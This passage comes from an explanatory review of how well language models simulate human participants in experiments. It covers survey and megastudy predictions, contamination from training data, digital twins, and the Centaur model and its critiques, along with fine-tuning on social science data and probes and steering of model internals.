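The number of passes also depends on the precision of the human studies, because an imprecise human estimate leaves a wide interval around any prediction's error, however good the model is. With two equal groups, an independent simulation can pass at a margin of 0.20 only if the human study has more than about 136 people per condition, or about 540 at a margin of 0.10. Shao and colleagues did this reanalysis after the fact and chose the 0.20 margin themselves, but the share of GPT-4's passes that a prediction of zero also achieved was similar in several other versions of the analysis.

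### Choosing among similar treatments

A megastudy is a large study that compares many treatments for the same outcome, such as 20 text messages that encourage people to get a flu vaccine. Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 15 megastudies, with 606 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated less closely with the measured effects than in the main archive, but about as closely as the pooled predictions of expert forecasters.

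Part of the reason may be that the treatments in a megastudy are similar. In the main archive, a model can score well by predicting on which topics opinions are easy to change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three messages about an unfamiliar policy have effects of 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36, while three messages about abortion have effects of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. If a model predicts 0.36, 0.34 and 0.32 for the first topic and 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 for the second, it reverses the order within each topic, but the correlation between predicted and actual effects across all six messages is still 0.98.

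Anyone choosing between messages on a single topic needs to know how those messages rank against each other, and a correlation across many topics is little help with that. Experts perform similarly, which suggests that these comparisons are hard for everybody. When a test compares several close variants, chance differences between groups of participants also account for more of the variation in the measured effects, which limits how high any forecaster's correlation can be.

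### New results from old ideas

An experiment run after a model's training cutoff can still closely resemble earlier ones. In a hypothetical 2023 experiment, people read that most of their neighbours recycle and then state whether they intend to recycle. A model with a 2021 cutoff can't have been trained on the result. But its training data probably describes dozens of earlier experiments in which learning what others do changed people's behaviour, and the model may simply predict the same effect.

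How much a correct prediction shows depends on which parts of the experiment are new:

| What is new | What the model may already have seen | What a correct prediction rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The result | The hypothesis, the text that participants read and similar experiments | Recall of this experiment's result |
| The result and the text | The hypothesis and earlier tests of it | Recall of the text as well |
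| The result, the text and the hypothesis | General writing about how people behave | Recall of close relatives of the experiment |

The 70 experiments in the archive come from across the social sciences, and many probably belong in the first two rows. Predicting a result from closely related experiments is still generalisation, but only to a similar case, and we can't infer from success at it how the model would do on a question that no one has studied.

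Researchers can measure how well a model generalises beyond published experiments by comparing it with a simple baseline. The baseline prediction for each new experiment is the average effect in the most similar published ones. If the model is no more accurate than this, a good literature search would have been enough. Researchers could also test the model separately on new studies whose results contradicted their hypotheses. A model that has learned only what researchers tend to expect would get those wrong.

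The human effect was not statistically significant in 93 of the 156 comparisons from the archive that Shao and colleagues examined, so always predicting a non-significant result would have been right 93 times. GPT-4 was right 91 or 110 times, depending on how they calculated the uncertainty of its predictions. It was much better at ranking effects than at predicting which ones would not be significant.

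When the true answer may be in the training data, a researcher can put false information in the prompt and see whether the predictions change. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* does this with survey results from 125 countries. The models predicted how willing people in each country think others are to act on climate change, using figures such as people's own willingness. When the researchers reversed those figures, so that high values became low ones, the average error rose for all four models, including from 13.2 to 18.5 percentage points for GPT and from 5.4 to 6.2 for Claude. This suggests that all four used the figures to some extent. Claude's small increase could mean that it relied more on what it remembered about each country, or that it gave less weight to figures that looked implausible.

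### A random sample of 1,500 new games

A new game may still closely resemble published ones. To address this, Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, defined a population of 883,320 games and drew 1,500 at random for people to play, so that the result holds for the whole population.

The researchers wrote instructions for the model based on theories of strategic thinking and used human data from a small number of related games to build a set of simulated players. They then tested those players on the new games in preregistered experiments. On average, the simulated players predicted people's first moves better than the game-theoretic equilibrium, a standard psychological model of how many steps ahead people think, or the same language model without the instructions.

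In a separate set of new games, the simulated players also predicted behaviour better than the most relevant published human data did. This is good evidence that the players did not succeed by copying the nearest known result. The survey archive lacks such a comparison with closely related experiments.

The improvement over the unmodified language model means that some of the ability to generalise came from the theory and human data that Manning and Horton supplied. A researcher who prompts an ordinary model to play a new game should not expect the same accuracy.

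### From survey answers to behaviour

In the 70 survey experiments, the treatments were mostly things to read, the outcomes were answers to questions, and the models had to predict the average of a large sample. Models have done worse when one of these features changes.

In a field experiment, the outcome is something people do in ordinary life, such as applying for a job or enrolling in a health plan. Researchers asked a language model to predict 1,261 conclusions of economics field experiments from descriptions of the experiments, and it got 78% right on average without any extra training. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so asking the same question again would seldom have corrected a mistake. It had particular difficulty with complex social issues such as ethnicity, much as GPT-4 did in the replications by Cui and colleagues.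 Many of the experiments were also old enough that the model's training data could have included them, so these figures may overstate how well it would do on unseen ones.

Predicting the direction of an effect is also easier than predicting its size. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* analyses thousands of online tests in which different readers saw different headlines for the same news story. GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical user would click on each headline. The differences between its predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect.

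This error is in the opposite direction to the one in the survey experiments. A researcher who halved every prediction because of the survey experiments would reduce the headline predictions from 39% of the real effect to about 20%. A correction works only for the kind of experiment it came from, so each new kind needs some human data of its own.

Accuracy also depends on the model. *LLMs in the Lab* compares data simulated by ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity with human data from a mathematics task and a social judgment task. All three got the direction of the effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size, while Perplexity's effect sizes were closest to the human results.

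### Beliefs that hardly changed

The smallest simulated response comes from an experiment that the model recognised. Shao and colleagues preregistered a test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two recent studies of climate attitudes. One study had 4,003 American participants, and its treatment group read that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. The other had 3,361 participants in 11 countries, all of whom believed in climate change, and its treatment group learned how widespread that view was in their own country. The researchers based each simulated participant on a real respondent's answers to the pre-treatment questions, and each one answered once with the information and once without it, in separate sessions.

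The information changed people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but it changed the beliefs of Sonnet's simulated participants by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. The pattern of changes was partly right, since the simulated participants who had most underestimated other people's support also changed their beliefs the most.

Sonnet did not reproduce the published percentage, even though it identified the American experiment in all 20 attempts when the researchers asked. Each prompt included the respondent's earlier estimate of what others think, and the model may have stayed too close to it, which could explain why the change was small.

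The main outcomes did not show this failure. They were intentions, such as whether people planned to discuss climate change, and Sonnet's effects were equivalent to the human ones in three of four tests. A prediction of no effect would have passed all four. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise the result on beliefs after seeing the data, so it needs replication, but the gap between the two changes is large.

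### Averages and individuals

A digital twin is a simulated participant built to answer as one particular person would. Predicting a person is harder than predicting an average, because errors about individuals can cancel out in the average. If a message raises Ann's support for a policy by two points and Ben's by none, a model that predicts one point for each gets the average right despite being wrong about both people.

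The most favourable result comes from Park, Zou and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and gave the interviews to a language model to create a simulated twin of each person. The twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the twins would get 68% right. The twins predicted personality traits and the outcomes of experiments comparably well. Their accuracy also varied less between racial and ideological groups than that of simulated participants based on demographic descriptions.

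*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports much weaker results. Its 19 preregistered studies compared members of an American panel with twins built from each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. The twins were only slightly more accurate than the same language model without any information about the person. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports another study in which twins failed to replicate the views of the people they represented.

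The two sets of figures measure different things, so they contradict each other less than they appear to. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" to a question. A twin that always answers "yes" will be right 80% of the time, although it has no information about who says "no". A model can therefore be accurate by predicting the majority answer, but a correlation across people depends only on how well it predicts the differences between them. The twins were also given different material, and a long interview may contain more about a person than a set of survey answers.

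Averages for subgroups fall between these two cases. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 generally predicted treatment effects well across demographic groups, though Bickley notes somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples. Surveys without a treatment have given worse results. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, written for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and portray some opinions as nearly universal.

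A model can exaggerate the difference between groups and still get the overall average right. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large second group support a policy. A model that gives 90% and 10% still produces the correct overall figure of 50%, but someone using the simulation to decide which group to address would see a gap of 80 percentage points instead of 20.

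## Models trained on experiments, and measurements inside models

In most tests so far, researchers had to guess what a model's training data contained. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen data, removes some of this guesswork. A researcher can fine-tune a model on some experiments, hold others back, and compare its predictions for the held-back experiments with those of the original model (the base model).

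The base model's training data is usually unknown and may include papers about the held-back experiments. Comparing the base model with its fine-tuned version partly addresses this problem, because both had the same earlier training. If fine-tuning improves the predictions, the improvement cannot come from new information about the held-back experiments. But it could come from the model getting better at using results it had already memorised.

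### How Centaur was trained and scored

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which had little success with the edited moral scenarios. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it from Llama 3.1 70B (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They collected 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, in a dataset called Psych-101. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and chose, and any feedback. They then trained the model to predict only the choices. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

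Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making. Many are bandit tasks, in which participants choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like slot machines. Binz and colleagues have not yet added social psychology, so Centaur offers only indirect evidence about topics such as conformity.

They scored the model by negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(p) over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.64, and 0.58 to about 0.56.

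### Four kinds of held-out data

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama and with specialised cognitive models, which are sets of equations that psychologists have written for particular tasks.

| What was new | Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | The 10% of people held back from each experiment | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Cover story | Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
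| Task structure | A bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain | Logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models did in nearly every experiment. However, it had trained on other people's choices in the same experiments, so its training data in effect already included the results. This test shows that Centaur can predict the choices of new people, but not that it can do so in new situations.

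Centaur's advantage over Llama carried over to a version of the two-step task with a new cover story. Psych-101 includes the usual version, in which participants travel by spaceship to planets in search of treasure, but not this one, which uses magic carpets. Other researchers had run the magic-carpet version with people, so this context substitution has its own human data.

A three-option bandit task has a structure that is new to Centaur, because Psych-101 has bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Guessing would score 1.10, and the specialised model, which had been fitted to a two-option task, did only slightly better. Llama is therefore the more demanding comparison, and Centaur clearly beat it.

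**A new domain.** Binz and colleagues deliberately left logical reasoning out of Psych-101. Centaur also improved on Llama in this domain, but the researchers had no suitable specialised model to compare it with. They also report good predictions from Centaur in six further types of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

The studies behind the last three rows appeared between 2020 and 2022, so Llama may have trained on papers about them. The 2024 preprint *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues) checked the Psych-101 prompts for signs of memorised text by looking for passages that become very easy to predict after the first few words, and found none. A model could pass checks of this kind and still know the findings, but that knowledge would be of limited help in predicting which key a particular person pressed next.

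Centaur and the human participants also saw different versions of the experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that nobody gave the text version to human participants, so the human data come from the original materials. It treats this as a missing comparison, much like a missing fresh human baseline.

### Predictions without the instructions

People often repeat their previous choice. If someone does so on 80% of trials in a two-option task, a model that predicts from this habit alone, with no information about what the options are, will have a negative log-likelihood of about 0.50 per trial. Guessing gives 0.69, and lower is better.

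Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, suspected that much of Centaur's success came from such habits. They found that Centaur outperformed specialised models even when the prompt described no task. On other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models once Xie and Zhu removed the person's earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur predicted people best. In one, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens, and press I to plant a tree or J to reject it. Liu and Ding changed the text in three ways:

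- They removed the instructions but kept the record of trees, choices and points. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. Centaur again beat the specialised models on all four tasks, which it could not have done by answering J every time.
- They removed everything except the key presses. Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks.

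Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text in every case, so it used some of what Liu and Ding removed. They still conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

The first two changes are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Without the instructions, a human reader could still work out the task from the record of trees and points. The order to answer J conflicts with the record, which shows a person pressing both keys. Centaur is meant to predict that person's choices, and a good prediction would take into account that the person is not following the order.

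The version with only key presses does not describe the task, so Centaur must have used patterns in the choices. But those patterns can reflect the task. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) shows this using choices generated by a known process in a four-option bandit task. In one setting, the process had no built-in tendency to repeat earlier choices. A Llama model trained on the data scored 0.392 when it saw the rewards and 0.475 when it did not, compared with 1.386 for guessing (lower is better). Anyone who follows rewards will stay with an option while it keeps giving them, so the choices alone carry much of the same information.

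Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had done enough "to shift the burden of proof" but had not refuted the wider research programme (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*). Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions by publication.

The most thorough response from other researchers is *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), which fine-tuned 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different kinds of information in about 30 experiments. One version kept participants' choices but replaced the details of what they saw, and the feedback they received, with generic placeholders. The models lost 75.7% of the information they had learned and predicted worse than chance. If earlier choices were enough to predict later ones, the placeholders should have made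 little difference.

That percentage may overstate how much the models rely on those details. Missing information alone should reduce performance only to about chance, so the below-chance results suggest that the unfamiliar placeholders also disrupted the models' answers.

Oh and Gobet's results on transfer are less encouraging. All 14 of their fine-tuned models predicted the behaviour of new participants in Psych-101 better than the best base model, which had 14 billion parameters. On 18 experiments from outside the dataset, only three of the 14 did. Most of the fine-tuned models were much smaller than that base model, which made it hard to beat, but the results show that success on familiar experiments is a poor guide to success on new ones.

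For simulated participants, it matters more how well a model predicts a choice without seeing earlier ones. A person in the bicycle experiment answers one question, so there is no habit to copy. Binz and colleagues tested something close to this in the preprint, using two datasets about gambles and delayed payments. When Centaur had to predict each response separately, it only matched the specialised models, so its advantage on those tasks depended on seeing the same person's earlier choices.

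### Running Centaur on its own choices

Centaur predicts a person's next choice from that person's real earlier choices, but when it simulates a participant, it has to continue from its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why accurate prediction does not guarantee accurate simulation. Suppose one option pays off 80% of the time for 50 trials and then only 20% of the time. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on most trials, because people switch only occasionally. In a simulation, however, the same model will repeat its own first choice on every trial, even after the payoffs change.

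Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this task and found that it adapted only weakly after the change, and in some runs never switched. Llama predicted individual choices less accurately, but its switching was closer to what was expected. However, the study judged the switching against a simple learning model, not against people.

They also used the horizon task, a bandit task from Psych-101 with human data. Participants have either one or six free choices, and with six they more often try the option that looks worse, because what they learn can help them later. Centaur predicted people's individual choices about as well as the specialised model did, but its own choices did not show this difference. A model can therefore train on an experiment, predict its participants' choices well and still fail to reproduce the treatment effect.

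Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same task. Their simulated participants earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues instead measured how often the model chose the better option at each step, and this pattern can differ from people's even when the total points are similar.

The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Psych-101. Participants sort cards by a rule they must infer from feedback, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

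### Whether Centaur explains anything

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) value Psych-101 as a resource but object more broadly that nobody has tested Centaur severely, that the model lacks basic human limits, and that predicting behaviour does not explain it.

Their example of a missing limit is digit span, the number of digits someone can repeat after hearing or reading them once, which is about seven for most adults. Centaur predicted people's responses on the Psych-101 version of this task better than the specialised model did. Bowers (2025) reports that when the researchers made the lists longer, Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits without a mistake. It could also respond accurately in one millisecond when told to.

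This is a failure to generalise from an experiment in Centaur's training data. A model that had learned how human memory works would have predicted errors on long lists. The failure is also evidence against the claim that Centaur itself has human dispositions, but not against the weaker claim that it holds useful information about people in some other situations.

Binz and colleagues give an example of how prediction might help explanation. They used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a description of how people choose between two products with expert ratings. In this description, people count the positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong. In these cases, people preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. The researchers changed the rule to a weighted average of the two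 strategies, and the new rule fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) extends the approach by building theories from Centaur's simulated choices and testing them on ten human experiments. Oh and Gobet see a more limited use for models like Centaur: estimating how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and thus how much a proper theory still has to explain. They trust such estimates only for the kinds of experiments the model was trained on.

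### Fine-tuning on social science experiments

Psych-101 has few experiments like those that social scientists want to simulate. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more relevant dataset, SocSci210, with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, and measured how closely its answers matched the distribution of human answers. On studies left entirely out of training, the match was 36% better than the base model's and 15% better than GPT-4o's, though another version of the abstract gives 26% and 13%. When the researchers fine-tuned on some conditions of a study and tested on the others, the match improved by 71%.

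These gains do not necessarily mean that the model predicts treatment effects better. Here is an invented version of the bicycle experiment with three possible answers:

| Willingness to lend again | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no apology | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| People, apology | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Base model, both conditions | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned model, both conditions | 30% | 40% | 30% |

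Fine-tuning reduces the total variation distance to the human answers from 0.60 to 0.10 in each condition, but the apology doesn't change either model's answers. The fine-tuned model has learned only that people's answers vary, which is true in almost every study.

The 71% gain has a similar weakness. A model that has seen the answers in one condition can predict nearly the same answers in another and usually be close, because most treatment effects are small. To show that the model has learned about treatments, researchers would need to test whether it predicts effects in held-back studies more accurately than the base model does, and more accurately than a prediction of zero effect.

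The held-back studies were also public, so the base model's training data may have included some of them. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by fine-tuning a model whose training data can be searched, such as either of the two OLMo models among Oh and Gobet's 14 models.

### Comparing model activity with brain activity

A model's behaviour alone is often consistent with several explanations. Some researchers therefore study the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and producing an answer.

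Binz and colleagues compared this activity with brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each brain region, they fitted an equation that predicted the scans from the model's activity, then tested it on scans they had not used for fitting. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, even though neither cover story in the scanning study was in Psych-101.

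One possible reason is that Centaur is good at predicting which key participants will press. In the preprint's breakdown, its predictions of brain activity were most accurate for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the keys with their right hands. Binz and colleagues say that Centaur's skill at predicting choices may explain this. In a second study, in which people only read sentences, fine-tuning made hardly any difference.

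A correlation of this kind shows that a model's activity contains information related to what people are doing, but not that the model uses this information to choose an answer or processes it as a brain does.

### Changing a representation in the dictator game

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can change the activity inside the model that represents it and see whether the answer changes. *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) applies this method to Llama 3.1 8B in a dictator game, where the model played someone who could transfer money to a stranger. Ma varied the player's gender and age, whether the instructions also allowed taking money, and whether the two would meet afterwards.

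The model worked out the final amounts correctly in 571 of 1,000 rounds, and Ma analysed only those. The model gave nothing in 35% of them and half in 65%. The odds of giving were 2.9 times as high when the instructions did not allow taking, and 2.3 times as high when the players would meet. They were 1.24 times as high for female players as for male players, but this difference was not statistically significant.

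Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. At each layer it represents a piece of text by 4,096 numbers, and each layer adds to the numbers from the one before. Ma averaged these numbers over many rounds and took differences:

gender direction = average activity for female players − average activity for male players

decision direction = average activity when giving half − average activity when giving nothing

In the reading step, Ma removed the part of the gender direction that it shared with age and the other variables, then calculated how much of the remainder pointed along the decision direction. Gender contributed very little, while the direction for the wording about giving or taking pointed almost exactly along the decision direction.

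However, reading the model's activity can mislead. The "give" wording was more common in rounds where the model gave money, so the decision direction partly reflects the difference in wording, whether or not the model used that part of its activity to decide.

The changing step avoids this problem. Ma added a multiple of the gender component to the model's activity as it played:

altered activity = original activity + α × gender component along the decision direction

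A positive α strengthens the component and a negative one reverses it. Ma tried 61 values of α at each of 31 layers, or 1,891 settings, and ran 1,000 rounds in each. If the model used this component as expected, a larger α should have made female players more generous relative to male ones, and a negative α should have had the opposite effect.

The gender difference was significant in 320 settings (17%), and in 315 of those, female players gave more often. But they also gave more often when α was negative, and the difference was almost unrelated to α. Ma concludes that the method can substantially change the model's decisions, but acknowledges that the changes follow no clear pattern.

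Chance could explain most of this. Before any change, the estimated gender difference was 0.21 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of about 0.19. If the true difference were 0.21 and the changes did nothing, about 20% of repeated runs would still show a significant difference, nearly always with female players giving more. The number of rounds with correct arithmetic also varied between settings about as much as it would by chance.

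The formula may be part of the reason, because it adds the same amount of activity for male and female players. This could make everyone more generous without changing the difference between them. Comparing the overall rate of giving at each value of α would be a better test. Ma could also add random directions of the same size, to check whether the gender component has an effect that they lack.

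Ma collected no human data and says the results concern the model's representations, not human behaviour. Even a clear effect would have shown only that the model uses information about gender, which could be a stereotype.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

Another way to look for recall is to identify the training documents that led to an answer. Searching public training data for matching text misses documents that say the same thing in different words.

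Influence functions are a more direct method, which estimates how the probability of an answer would change if a document had slightly more or less weight in training. When a simulated participant forgives the neighbour after an apology, the most influential documents might be reports of apology experiments, which would suggest that the model recalled the finding. If they were instead hundreds of novels, advice columns and forum posts about quarrels, that would suggest it learned a more general pattern.

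Neither result would be conclusive, because the method only approximates influence and a model can generalise from a published experiment as well as memorise it. The influence may also be spread so thinly over millions of documents that the ten most influential account for very little of it.

The cleanest test is to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data include a given experiment and everything written about it. If only the copy trained with the experiment reproduces the result, recall is the likely explanation. If both do, the model doesn't need to have read about the experiment to reproduce it. Training a large model twice is expensive, and filtering out every summary of a famous study is difficult. A cheaper test is to fine-tune a model on a made-up finding, such as that apologies make people less forgiving, and measure how far its simulated answers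 move towards that finding.

### What internal evidence would have to show

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activity that separates vignettes with an apology from those without. To count as internalised social information, the same direction should also appear when someone apologises for a broken vase or makes amends without saying "sorry". Otherwise it may only be detecting the word.

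Strengthening the direction should make simulated participants more forgiving, and weakening it should make them less forgiving, while random changes of the same size should have little effect. The effect of an apology should also depend on the situation, as it does for people. For example, an apology for last week's noise should do less to excuse a late bicycle than an apology for the lateness. Testing this requires human answers to the same new vignettes. The direction should still be present, and have the same effect, in a copy of the model trained without the published experiments on apologies.

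This research is at an early stage. Ma located directions for several social variables and tried to change one in a single game with one small model, but found no clear relation between the strength of the change and the model's answers. Binz and colleagues linked Centaur's internal activity to brain scans but did not alter it. Neither study tested whether a direction found in one story controls a model's answers in another.
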